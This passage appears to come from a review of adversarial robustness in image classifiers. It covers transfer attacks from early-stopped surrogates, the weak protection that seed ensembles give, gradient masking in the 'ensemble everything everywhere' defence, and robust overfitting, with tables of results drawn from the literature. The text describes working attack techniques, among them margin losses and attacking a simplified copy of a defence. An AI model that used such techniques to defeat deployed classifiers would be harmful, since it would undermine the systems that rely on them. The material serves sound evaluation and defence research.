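In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) give the most detailed record of how transfer changes during training. They trained two ResNet18 networks (standard 18-layer image classifiers) separately on CIFAR-10 and saved a checkpoint of each after every epoch. They then attacked every third checkpoint of the first network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on every third checkpoint of the second, which gave 900 combinations. For each attack, they ran 20 steps of I-FGSM, essentially PGD without the random start, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

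Surrogates from epochs 20 to 40 worked well against the second network at almost every stage of its training, and better than surrogates from later epochs. The best surrogate was therefore not always the one at the same stage of training as the target.

Miller and Vosoughi also attacked five fully trained targets, most of which another group had published. The next table gives each target's accuracy under I-FGSM attacks from a ResNet18 surrogate, taken either at its best intermediate epoch or at the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

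| Target | Surrogate stopped early | Surrogate fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.20% | 22.40% |
| SENet18 | 2.79% | 24.43% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.79% | 22.36% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.61% | 35.42% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.13% | 21.60% |

The first column shows that fully trained networks share many weaknesses, even across architectures. Miller and Vosoughi report that the best surrogate epoch was consistent across targets, so the five figures should refer to the same altered images. They add up to 15.5%, so at least one of the five networks still classified the image correctly in at most 15.5% of cases. For at least 84% of the images, the same altered version fooled all five networks. Attacks from a fully trained surrogate miss many of these shared perturbations, so they understate how much the targets have in common.

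The effect also appeared on ImageNet, though it was smaller. Stopping a DenseNet121 surrogate early lowered the accuracy of a separately trained DenseNet121 from 8.48% to 2.56%. Early stopping made almost no difference when the surrogate was MobileNetV2. The effect was weaker with Adam. When the step size rose and fell repeatedly, transfer did too. Miller and Vosoughi found no advantage for intermediate epochs in transfer between two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks.

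They attribute the advantage partly to gradient similarity. The surrogate's gradients suddenly became more similar to the target's after epoch 30, when the step size dropped to a tenth, and transfer improved at the same time. But in many pairs, similarity stayed high in later epochs while transfer got worse. They also attribute the advantage to low curvature, meaning that the surrogate's gradient changes slowly as the input moves. In four of the five architectures, curvature was lowest around the best epoch for attacks. When curvature is high, an iterative attack can end at a small local peak of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't have. A regression on both factors, with a separate constant for each surrogate architecture, accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy.

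The gradient direction also misses most of the places where an attack might succeed. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched the space around each of 100 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the class boundary is close. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. Two networks might therefore have quite different nearest boundaries and still share adversarial examples somewhere near the image, though the study did not examine whether they do.

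### Robust features first, or flat regions

A popular explanation of why early surrogates work is that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. An attack using an early surrogate would then target the robust features, which are more widely shared. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested this explanation in *Going Further* with the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues, whose images were altered so that either robust or non-robust features dominate. If the explanation is right, a surrogate trained on the robust images should get worse as training continues, while one trained on the non-robust images should get better.

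For both, transfer to ordinary networks peaked around epochs 50 and 100, just after each cut in the step size, and then declined. Gubri and colleagues then reversed the test by training a surrogate on ordinary images and attacking targets trained on the altered datasets. Attacks from the same early epoch worked best against every target.

The evidence from robust images is less conclusive than the evidence from non-robust images. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained in the ordinary way on robust images picks up non-robust features again. Its accuracy was 42.2% under an attack with a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, and most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the predictions of networks trained from other seeds. A surrogate trained this way therefore doesn't rely only on robust features. Against targets trained on non-robust images, an early surrogate should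 have been a poor choice if it had learned mainly robust features, but it was the best one.

Gubri and colleagues propose sharpness as the cause. A network is in a sharp region if changing its weights slightly raises the loss a lot, and in a flat one if it doesn't. Sharpness differs from Miller and Vosoughi's curvature, which concerns changes to the input. Gubri and colleagues tracked two measures of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the sum of all its eigenvalues, and both dropped abruptly whenever the step size fell. Transfer peaked at the same moments. When they cut the step size only once, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with the cut. With a constant step size, transfer levelled off without a peak.

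The stronger test was to make the surrogate flat on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training away from narrow low points. Gubri and colleagues used an unusually large ρ of 0.3 and compared the surrogates' success against ten CIFAR-10 targets with a budget of 4/255:

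| Surrogate | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, complete | 56.1% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 70.2% |
| Average of the weights from late epochs | 60.3% |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3, complete | 85.5% |

The SAM surrogate was trained to the end and still beat the one stopped early by 15 percentage points. Long training therefore doesn't make a surrogate worse by itself, and the surrogate's quality seems to depend on where training ends up. Crawford and colleagues used SAM with the same ρ and found that 16.2% of examples were seed-specific at a budget of 3/255, compared with 39.6% after ordinary training. A flat network apparently has fewer weaknesses of its own, so an attack on it is more likely to find one that other networks share.

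Flatness is probably not the whole cause. Averaging the weights from late epochs also leads to flatter regions, but on CIFAR-10 it helped less than stopping early. SAM also changes other properties of a network, including its accuracy on ordinary images, which fell somewhat on ImageNet at this ρ. Still, a flatness explanation fits both the early peaks and the success of fully trained SAM surrogates, while the robust-features-first account fits neither very well.

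### Checkpoints as surrogates

A later attack uses many stages of one training run together. Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, saved checkpoints of a ResNet-18 over 100 epochs and gave each one a weight that falls with its overfitting:

pₜ ∝ exp( −(training accuracy − validation accuracy) )

They discarded checkpoints with very low validation accuracy, kept those with the largest weights, and computed the attack using the mean loss of about 40 of them. On ImageNet, adding the most overfitted checkpoints made the attack less successful.

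With a budget of 16/255, the checkpoint attack fooled four CIFAR-10 targets 99.9% of the time on average. An attack using 40 fully trained surrogates, ten from each of four architectures, succeeded 98.2% of the time. The difference is small because both rates are close to the maximum, but the checkpoints required one training run instead of 40. Against an ordinarily trained ensemble of three small networks, the checkpoint attack succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 85.9% for an attack using four fully trained surrogates.

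Li and colleagues also trained the surrogate on 5,000 images and the targets on the other 45,000, and the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. Networks with no training images in common evidently still share weaknesses, as we would expect if the weaknesses come from features of the task.

### Good surrogates and similar members

These results are about stopping an attacker's surrogate early, but the claim about training length is about stopping a defender's ensemble members early. A surrogate is good if perturbations computed from its gradients also fool other networks. Transfer of adversarial examples between two members stopped early also depends on how sensitive each member is to perturbations computed on the other.

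The linear model of leftover initial weights shows the difference. Each network's input gradient again has a shared part and a perpendicular part of its own, here of lengths s and r. A step of Euclidean length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by

ε · s_target · s_surrogate / √(s_surrogate² + r_surrogate²)

The fraction depends only on the surrogate, and s_target depends only on the target. The table gives the rise in loss as a fraction of ε for three hypothetical kinds of network.

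| Kind of network | s | r | Attack on a fully trained target | Attack on another of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stopped early, still sensitive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Stopped early, less sensitive | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

Both kinds of early network are equally good surrogates for attacking fully trained targets. But stopping ensemble members early doubles the damage from attacks transferred between them in one case and cuts it by 40% in the other. The gradients of two early-stopped members have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in both cases, compared with 0.2 for fully trained members. The damage therefore falls in the second case because each member is less sensitive to perturbations, even though the members' gradients are more alike.

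Telling these cases apart requires the transfer rate between two networks stopped at the same epoch. Both networks were stopped at the same epoch in 30 of Miller and Vosoughi's 900 combinations. They report that surrogates from epochs 20 to 40 worked well on almost all target epochs, presumably including epochs 20 to 40, and that surrogates from later epochs did worse. If so, attacks transferred more easily between two networks stopped early than between two fully trained ones, which is the opposite of what the claim about training length implies. This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of networks, and the results appear as a surface plot without numbers for individual combinations. A target stopped early also makes more mistakes without any attack, which lowers its accuracy under attack too.

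The same experiment is more informative about an outside attacker, who can stop training the surrogate at any epoch. Attacks built on surrogates from the best range of epochs succeeded against the second network at nearly every stage of its training, so stopping that network early would have given it little protection. Adversarially trained networks had no best range in the middle of training, and the surrogate results give no reason to expect that stopping them early would make their weaknesses more or less alike.

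## How seed ensembles fare under attack

An ensemble of ordinary networks that differ only in their seeds gives almost no protection at the perturbation budgets researchers usually test. On CIFAR-10, attackers with full access defeat such ensembles almost completely at about a third of the usual budget, and attackers with only surrogate models can do so at the full budget. Increasing the ensemble from three members to eight changes very little. The much higher scores that some studies report for ensembles come mostly from weak attacks or from members that differ in more than the seed.

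### The CIFAR-10 baseline

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested seed ensembles as a baseline for a training method that deliberately makes members differ. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from 3, 5 or 8 copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, each trained for 200 epochs.

The white-box test attacked the whole ensemble with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. The transfer test used other seed ensembles of the same architecture as surrogates. Three attack methods and two loss functions produced 30 altered versions of each image, and an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The figures are averages over three independent runs, on 1,000 test images. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255.

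| Members | Clean accuracy | Transfer, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 9.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 94.4% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

*Ensemble-in-One*, by Cai, Ning and colleagues, reprints this baseline with slightly different white-box accuracies of 1.5%, 2.1% and 3.2%, and a transfer accuracy of 0.0% for every ensemble size. The transfer attack looks stronger here only because its budget is 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the white-box attack. At equal budgets, the white-box attack does more damage, as expected.

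The transfer test is very strict because all 30 versions of an image must fail. Grefenstette and colleagues gave the attacker only one version of each image, built with a budget of 8/255 on two surrogates with different architectures. At the end of training, a single ordinary network kept 27% accuracy, an ensemble of two kept 22% and an ensemble of four kept 26%. These scores are higher than in the stricter test, but adding members again made no clear difference.

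### Why more members help so little

Each member is very easy to fool, and voting or averaging can't make up for members that nearly always fail. The members also tend to fail when an image is moved in the same direction. Yang and colleagues plotted the predictions of three members around a test image and found that moving the image along one direction, taken from a surrogate ensemble, made all three misclassify it.

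The first-order calculation for averaged ensembles estimates how much a white-box attack weakens as the ensemble grows. If the members' gradients have equal length and a pairwise cosine of 0.3, the attack has 0.73 of its full effect on three members and 0.62 on eight, so an attacker needs only about 17% more budget to do the same damage to the larger ensemble. Even if the gradients were unrelated, the attacker would need only 63% more. In that case, attacking eight members with a budget of 0.03 would be like attacking three with 0.018, and the three-member baseline's accuracy is already down to 1.1% at 0.01 and to zero at 0.02.

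Against a transfer attack, the same calculation predicts no gain from adding members, because a step along the surrogate's gradient raises every member's loss by the same amount on average. This fits the nearly constant 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.7% in the table. Adding members evens out the differences between images and seeds, but it doesn't weaken the part of the attack that works on every member.

A white-box attack becomes less effective as the ensemble grows, because the peculiarities of single members matter less. The attacker can still exploit the weakness that the members share, which a transfer attacker with many surrogates can also exploit. Accuracy under the transfer attack is therefore a rough ceiling on the accuracy that extra seeds can achieve against a white-box attack. In the baseline, that ceiling is below 10% at a budget of 0.01.

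Adversarially trained members are much more robust to begin with, but combining them adds only a little. Grefenstette and colleagues averaged two networks that had been adversarially trained separately. Under 500 steps of PGD at 8/255, the pair kept 47% accuracy, compared with 44% for a single network and 52% for a pair trained as one model. Yang and colleagues trained whole ensembles adversarially, and white-box accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.03 was 48.2% with three members and 48.9% with eight.

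### Scores that disappear with a longer attack

A plain ensemble can look far more robust than a single network if the attack stops too soon. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked an ordinary network and an ensemble of two at a budget of 8/255, using the point in training at which each had done best against a short attack:

| Target | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9% | 4% |
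| Ensemble of two | 38% | 2% |

The ensemble seemed four times as robust as the single network after 20 steps, but was no more robust after 500. Its members seem to have been trained together on the ensemble's loss, so it differs slightly from a strict seed ensemble.

In the same experiment, Grefenstette and colleagues trained networks for 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 epochs. Against short attacks, the ordinary networks became somewhat more robust after 200,000 to 300,000 steps, then lost this robustness as training continued. But with enough attack steps, the robustness of such networks was close to zero even at their best. The rise and fall therefore reflected how quickly the attack found a perturbation, rather than whether one existed. A researcher who tested only with short attacks could wrongly conclude that long training had weakened the networks and that stopping earlier would have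 protected them.

One reason a short attack can fail is that a very confident network has almost no gradient. A network first computes a raw score for each class (a logit), and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With two classes, a lead of m for the correct class gives it the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.0067 for a lead of 5 and 0.000045 for a lead of 10. Beyond a lead of about 17, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. An attack that differentiates through this probability then gets a gradient of zero and doesn't move at all, even if a slightly different image would be misclassified.

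Long training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the margin on examples that the network already classifies correctly. A poorly designed attack may therefore overstate the robustness of fully trained networks relative to networks stopped early. But apparent robustness falls late in training in Grefenstette and colleagues' curves, so we can't safely assume the direction of the error.

### What a fair test requires

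The attack has to target the ensemble's combined output. Attacking one member and then testing the resulting inputs on the whole ensemble is only a transfer attack, and a real attacker with full access would not limit themselves to that.

To get around saturated probabilities, the attacker can work with the logits directly. Grefenstette and colleagues lowered the quantity

z_correct − max z_other

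which is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival. It falls below zero exactly when the network misclassifies the input, and its gradient doesn't shrink as confidence grows. They kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. On their best ensemble, four members that had gone through adversarial training as one model, the strongest attack left 49.7% accuracy. When they removed the softmax and averaged the members' logits, the figure was 48.7%. The softmax was therefore probably hiding little in that case.

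Restarts matter because a gradient search can get stuck. If one random start finds an existing adversarial example half the time and the starts are independent, five starts find it 97% of the time. In practice, when one start fails, the next is more likely to fail too, so restarts help less than this and can't replace a better loss function.

Comparing accuracy under different attacks can expose a bad test. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and can also use the transfer attacker's images, so white-box accuracy should never be higher than transfer accuracy at the same budget. Yang and colleagues found that it was higher for an eight-member ensemble built with ADP, another diversity method. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under the white-box attack and 0.4% under transfer. They took this as a sign of hidden gradients.

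Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might find more images that fool the ensemble. A low score is still conclusive, since the attacker has already produced such images. The near-zero results for plain seed ensembles are therefore more reliable than any of the favourable results for other kinds of ensemble.

### Gradient masking in a self-ensemble

A defence masks its gradients if they don't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradients misses them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a recent case in which combining many predictions masked the gradients.

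"Ensemble everything everywhere" combines several predictions from one network, so it is a self-ensemble rather than a seed ensemble. The defence feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers. It then combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from determining the result. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and then takes the third-highest remaining score for each class.

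The random noise makes the loss surface very spiky, and CrossMax makes it hard to climb, probably in part because the output for a class depends mainly on whichever layer ranks third, which can change from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues removed these obstacles one by one. The last four rows are cumulative, and the budget is 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
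| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, on a copy that averages the layers' scores in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Also averaging gradients over repeated random noise | 27.5% |
| Also more repetitions and a different loss function | 11.3% |

Taking the better of this attack and a second one reduced accuracy to 10.9%. The largest single drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain mean, attacking that easier copy, and testing the resulting images on the real defence. The same method works against a seed ensemble that uses voting.

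Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack on a version of the network altered so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. This test is useful for any ensemble because a failure shows that the attack is too weak, even if no one has found a stronger one.

These figures were corrected after the developer of the defence found that a bug in the first version of the evaluation let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted budget. The final results use only 100 test images, so the 11% accuracy has a sampling error of about three percentage points, which is far too small to affect the contrast with 62%. An averaged seed ensemble uses neither random noise nor CrossMax, so it avoids these two sources of masking, but its members can still saturate.

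### Ensembles that differ in more than the seed

Members that differ in their training settings or data may resist transfer attacks better than members that differ only by seed. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) compares standard ensembles with distributed ones, in which each member trains on its own slice of the data. In the simplest distributed version, all members shared the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, but each tuned its own learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The attacks combined several surrogate models, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

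| Members | Standard, clean | Standard, under attack | Separately tuned, clean | Separately tuned, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 87% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 35% | 84% | 70% |
| 7 | 94% | 37% | 81% | 74% |

The members of the standard ensembles may differ in more than their random seeds, since the study describes ensemble learning as combining different architectures. The ensembles' figures of 31% to 37% also cannot be compared with the 0% for Yang and colleagues' baseline, because the two studies used different surrogates and scoring.

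Andreina and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each choice. Separate tuning was associated with a gain of 34.5 percentage points, and each extra member with a gain of 2.9 points. Varying the architecture, optimiser or schedule had no statistically significant effect. The result for architecture is surprising, because one would expect two architectures to differ more than two learning rates do.

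The regression can't show whether tuning alone produced the gain, because every separately tuned ensemble also split the data between its members, while each member of a standard ensemble trained on all of it. In a seven-member ensemble with split data, each member trained on about 7,000 images. Uneven mixes of classes between the slices made no difference to robustness, but that doesn't test the effect of having less data. Li and colleagues' transfer attack succeeded even though its surrogate and targets shared no training images, which suggests that separate data isn't enough to prevent transfer. Separate tuning and data splitting may also have made each member less sensitive to any perturbation. In a parallel experiment on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, separate tuning had no significant effect, although robust accuracy there was already around 94%.

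The scores under attack can also overstate how often the ensembles answer correctly. Andreina and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the ensemble's answer, so an image that the ensemble got wrong from the start counts as robust if the wrong answer stays the same. That explains how one seven-member ensemble could score 80% under one of the attacks with a clean accuracy of 79%. The separately tuned ensemble of seven scored 74% under attack but got 19% of the clean images wrong, so its share of correct answers under attack could have been as low as 74% − 19% = 55%. That is still well above the standard ensemble's 37%, so its advantage is real for these attacks, although its clean accuracy is 13 points lower. The study didn't include white-box attacks.

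Mixing very different types of model doesn't reliably help either. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested network intrusion detectors, which label traffic as normal or as an attack. The plain ensembles were built from decision trees, several methods that combine many trees, and neural networks. The adversary altered records of malicious traffic until a neural-network surrogate labelled them as normal, then tried them on the other detectors.

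On average, the surrogate-based attack succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against averaged probabilities and 52% against a model trained to combine the members' outputs. The average for single models was 56% according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 41%. The best single models resisted the attack better than the ensembles. The model types that Alatawi selected for the ensembles included the surrogate's, which may have helped the attacker a little.

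Success rates differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Against the plain ensembles, PGD succeeded 98% of the time and FGSM 95%, while two attacks that rarely worked on single models succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time. This pattern is expected from majority voting, which makes the more common outcome among members even more common for the ensemble. Combining models therefore helped against attacks that were already weak and did little or nothing against the strongest ones.

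### Judging a defence on one set of seeds

The seed can affect robustness much more than it affects clean accuracy. In January 2026, researchers reported that certified robustness varies greatly between seeds. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that the network answers correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Since no attack is involved, an attacker's luck can't explain the variation. Part of it might come from the proof method, which may give looser guarantees for some networks than for others.

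A defence that does well on one set of seeds may just have had lucky seeds. Suppose that robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between independently trained ensembles. If a researcher trains one ensemble with each of two equally good methods, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a 4-point lead is very weak evidence that one method is better. With five ensembles per method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.9 points. Reporting only the best of ten ensembles would raise the reported accuracy by about 4.6 points on average, without any improvement in the method.

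For baseline seed ensembles, Cai and colleagues report white-box results of 1.5%, 2.1% and 3.2%, all higher than Yang and colleagues' three-run averages of 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.8%. Cai and colleagues' figures probably come from a single run, because the neighbouring figures for DVERGE match single-run results in the original study. For three-member DVERGE ensembles, the single run gave 40.0% and the average was 37.4%. The 2.6-point difference is larger than the whole gain from adding five members to the baseline ensemble.

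Experiments on seed ensembles still need to be repeated with different seeds, even though each ensemble averages over its members. Three networks are a small sample of seeds, and the members of one ensemble can't show how much a second ensemble would differ. In a test of training length, researchers can reduce the noise by saving an early and a late copy of each member from the same training run. Each early ensemble then has a late counterpart with the same seeds, so researchers can compare the two within each set of seeds before averaging over several sets.

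## What early stopping gains and costs

Early stopping makes adversarially trained networks much more robust when they are trained without extra data. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint of one such network had robust accuracy 8 percentage points higher than the final checkpoint, and clean accuracy only half a point lower. The robustness gain from stopping ordinary training early is less certain, and is probably close to zero for image classifiers at the usual perturbation budgets. These results concern single networks. There seems to be no published experiment that stops a seed ensemble at different epochs and tests whether greater diversity makes the early ensemble more robust.

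### Weak features in ordinary training

Later epochs could raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness if the network comes to rely more on non-robust features. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μy and variance 1, where μ is small. With 3,072 weak features and μ = 0.054, their average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with a max-norm budget of 2μ, about 0.11, can shift the mean of every weak feature to −μy. The average then has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time.

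The theorem is that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

against an attacker with a budget of at least 2μ. For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the two kinds of feature conflict. After the attack, an input with label 1 has weak features that indicate −1, but x₁ still equals 1 in 95% of cases. The same combination occurs in 5% of unaltered inputs with label −1. A classifier that predicts 1 for this combination resists the attack but misclassifies those unaltered inputs. Since the combination is 19 times as common under attack, each percentage point of clean error can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

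The result depends on the assumptions that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse all the other features. No classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on such data, even with unlimited training examples. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, object that real image classes seem to be well separated, so a highly accurate and robust classifier should exist. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, replying that ordinary networks might rely on fragile features even if a better classifier exists.

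The bound also doesn't involve training time. Early stopping wouldn't help a linear classifier on this task, because the classifier has almost no robust accuracy after even one gradient step. Suppose it starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step on the logistic loss, averaged over unlimited data. Its weights are then proportional to the average of y·x, which is 0.9 for x₁ and 0.054 for each weak feature. Together, the weak features contribute about 9 to the average score, roughly 11 times as much as x₁. The classifier already has about 99.9% clean accuracy and 0.3% robust accuracy.

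Early stopping can help in this way only if networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) present evidence for that order in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They trained a network on images whose robust and non-robust features pointed to different labels. The network learned the robust features first, then partly forgot them as it learned the non-robust ones. They also measured the cosine similarity between a network's loss gradient at an image and its gradient at a slightly noisy copy. The similarity fell during ordinary training but stayed close to 1 throughout adversarial training.

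The cosine measures only how quickly the gradient changes direction, not robustness. Gubri and colleagues also found no sign of a trade-off between the two kinds of feature when they stopped surrogates early. But their experiments tested how well attacks transferred, so they don't rule out a change in the network's own robustness.

Comparisons between different networks often show that the more accurate ones are less robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports this pattern across 18 ImageNet models. Benz and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, raised a ResNet50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy under a weak PGD attack from 29.2% to 9.2%. But comparisons between models that differ in design are poor evidence of how accuracy and robustness change from one epoch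 to the next in a single model.

### Fitting wrong labels

Networks can also become less robust late in training by fitting mislabelled examples. Sanyal and colleagues proved that even a small share of wrong labels can make every classifier that fits them vulnerable. In the simplest version of their theorem, the data lie in N balls of radius ρ, each with one class and an equal share of the data. Each training label is wrong with probability q. If the number of training examples is at least

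(N / q) · log(N / α)

then with probability at least 1 − α, every ball contains a mislabelled example. With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and α = 5%, this takes about 76,000 examples.

A classifier that fits all the training labels gives a wrong answer at each mislabelled example. Every other input in the same ball is at most 2ρ from that example, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ always succeeds on those inputs. The classifier may still be right everywhere else and have almost perfect clean accuracy.

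The theorem holds for any classifier, including an ensemble whose combined prediction fits every training label. Using different seeds does not protect the ensemble, because all members learn from the same wrong labels.

Early stopping might improve adversarial robustness, because networks tend to fit wrong labels late. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) describes a network that fitted its corrupted training labels almost perfectly after 200 epochs. When training stopped early, the network predicted the correct labels, even for the corrupted examples. These experiments didn't include adversarial attacks, so the benefit for robustness is an inference.

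Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of adversarial vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks trained to fit added label noise were more vulnerable. But they report that removing the noise isn't enough to make a network robust, and that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. Their theorem assumes that labels are wrong at random. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that human labellers' mistakes do less harm than random errors at the same rate.

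### Steeper gradients and accuracy by epoch

As training continues, a network's outputs can become more sensitive to small changes in the input. Whether this makes the network easier to attack depends on how large a change in output the attacker needs. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, use a bound from earlier work on the Euclidean length of a successful perturbation δ:

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

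Here c is the rise in loss that the attacker needs, g is the input gradient of the loss, and σ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. We can take the loss to be minus the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, so that c is simply the size of that lead. The following values are for illustration:

| Change during training | c | ‖g‖ | σ | Lower bound on ‖δ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
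| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Steeper gradient | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.23 |
| More curvature | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Steeper gradient and larger lead | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.44 |

A steeper gradient lowers the bound if the lead stays the same, but long training usually increases the lead too. In the last row, the larger lead more than offsets the steeper gradient. Lyu and Li found that longer training increased the distance an input had to move before the answer changed, so steeper gradients don't necessarily make a network less robust.

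*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) has the clearest record of how clean accuracy and accuracy under attack change by epoch in ordinary training. The record covers graph networks trained on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of scientific articles. Clean accuracy rose until it levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. At that peak, clean accuracy was already close to its final value, so stopping there would have lowered it only slightly. The paper also derives a theoretical bound under which more epochs make the network more vulnerable.

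Ordinary image classifiers probably don't have a similarly useful peak. Grefenstette and colleagues saw one under attacks with few steps, but when the attack had enough steps, robust accuracy stayed close to zero throughout training. Early stopping may still help at attack budgets small enough for ordinary networks to retain some robustness.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, a network can keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting and found it in every dataset they tried. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the step size first dropped at epoch 100. By the end of training at epoch 200, it had risen to 51.4%.

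With early stopping, simpler adversarial training matched the 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method that balances clean and robust error. TRADES had also been stopped early, and its robust error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had therefore come from the choice of stopping point.

The next table converts their errors into accuracies. The budget is 8/255 in the max norm, except for ImageNet, where it is 4/255. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

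| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The table gives the clean accuracy of the best checkpoint, which is the one with the highest robust accuracy. On the first three datasets, stopping there lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On ImageNet it improves both robust and clean accuracy, although the results varied a great deal between epochs. Clean accuracy rose after the best checkpoint in five of the six CIFAR-10 experiments, which used different training methods and norms, but it fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 with a Euclidean budget.

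Neither smoother step-size schedules nor larger networks prevented robust overfitting, although larger networks were more robust overall. Two forms of data augmentation reduced it, but neither beat early stopping. A short run can sometimes replace an early checkpoint from a longer one. With FGSM adversarial training, a complete 50-epoch run ended at 53.2% robust error, while the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run had 53.7%. Shorter runs did worse, and longer ones overfitted.

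### How more data changes the best stopping point

The cause of robust overfitting is still debated, but too little training data is a common explanation. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding images generated by a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. Each training epoch had the same number of steps regardless of how many generated images were available, so extra computation during training can't explain the gains.

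The next table gives results for 400-epoch runs under AutoAttack, with a max-norm budget of 8/255.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
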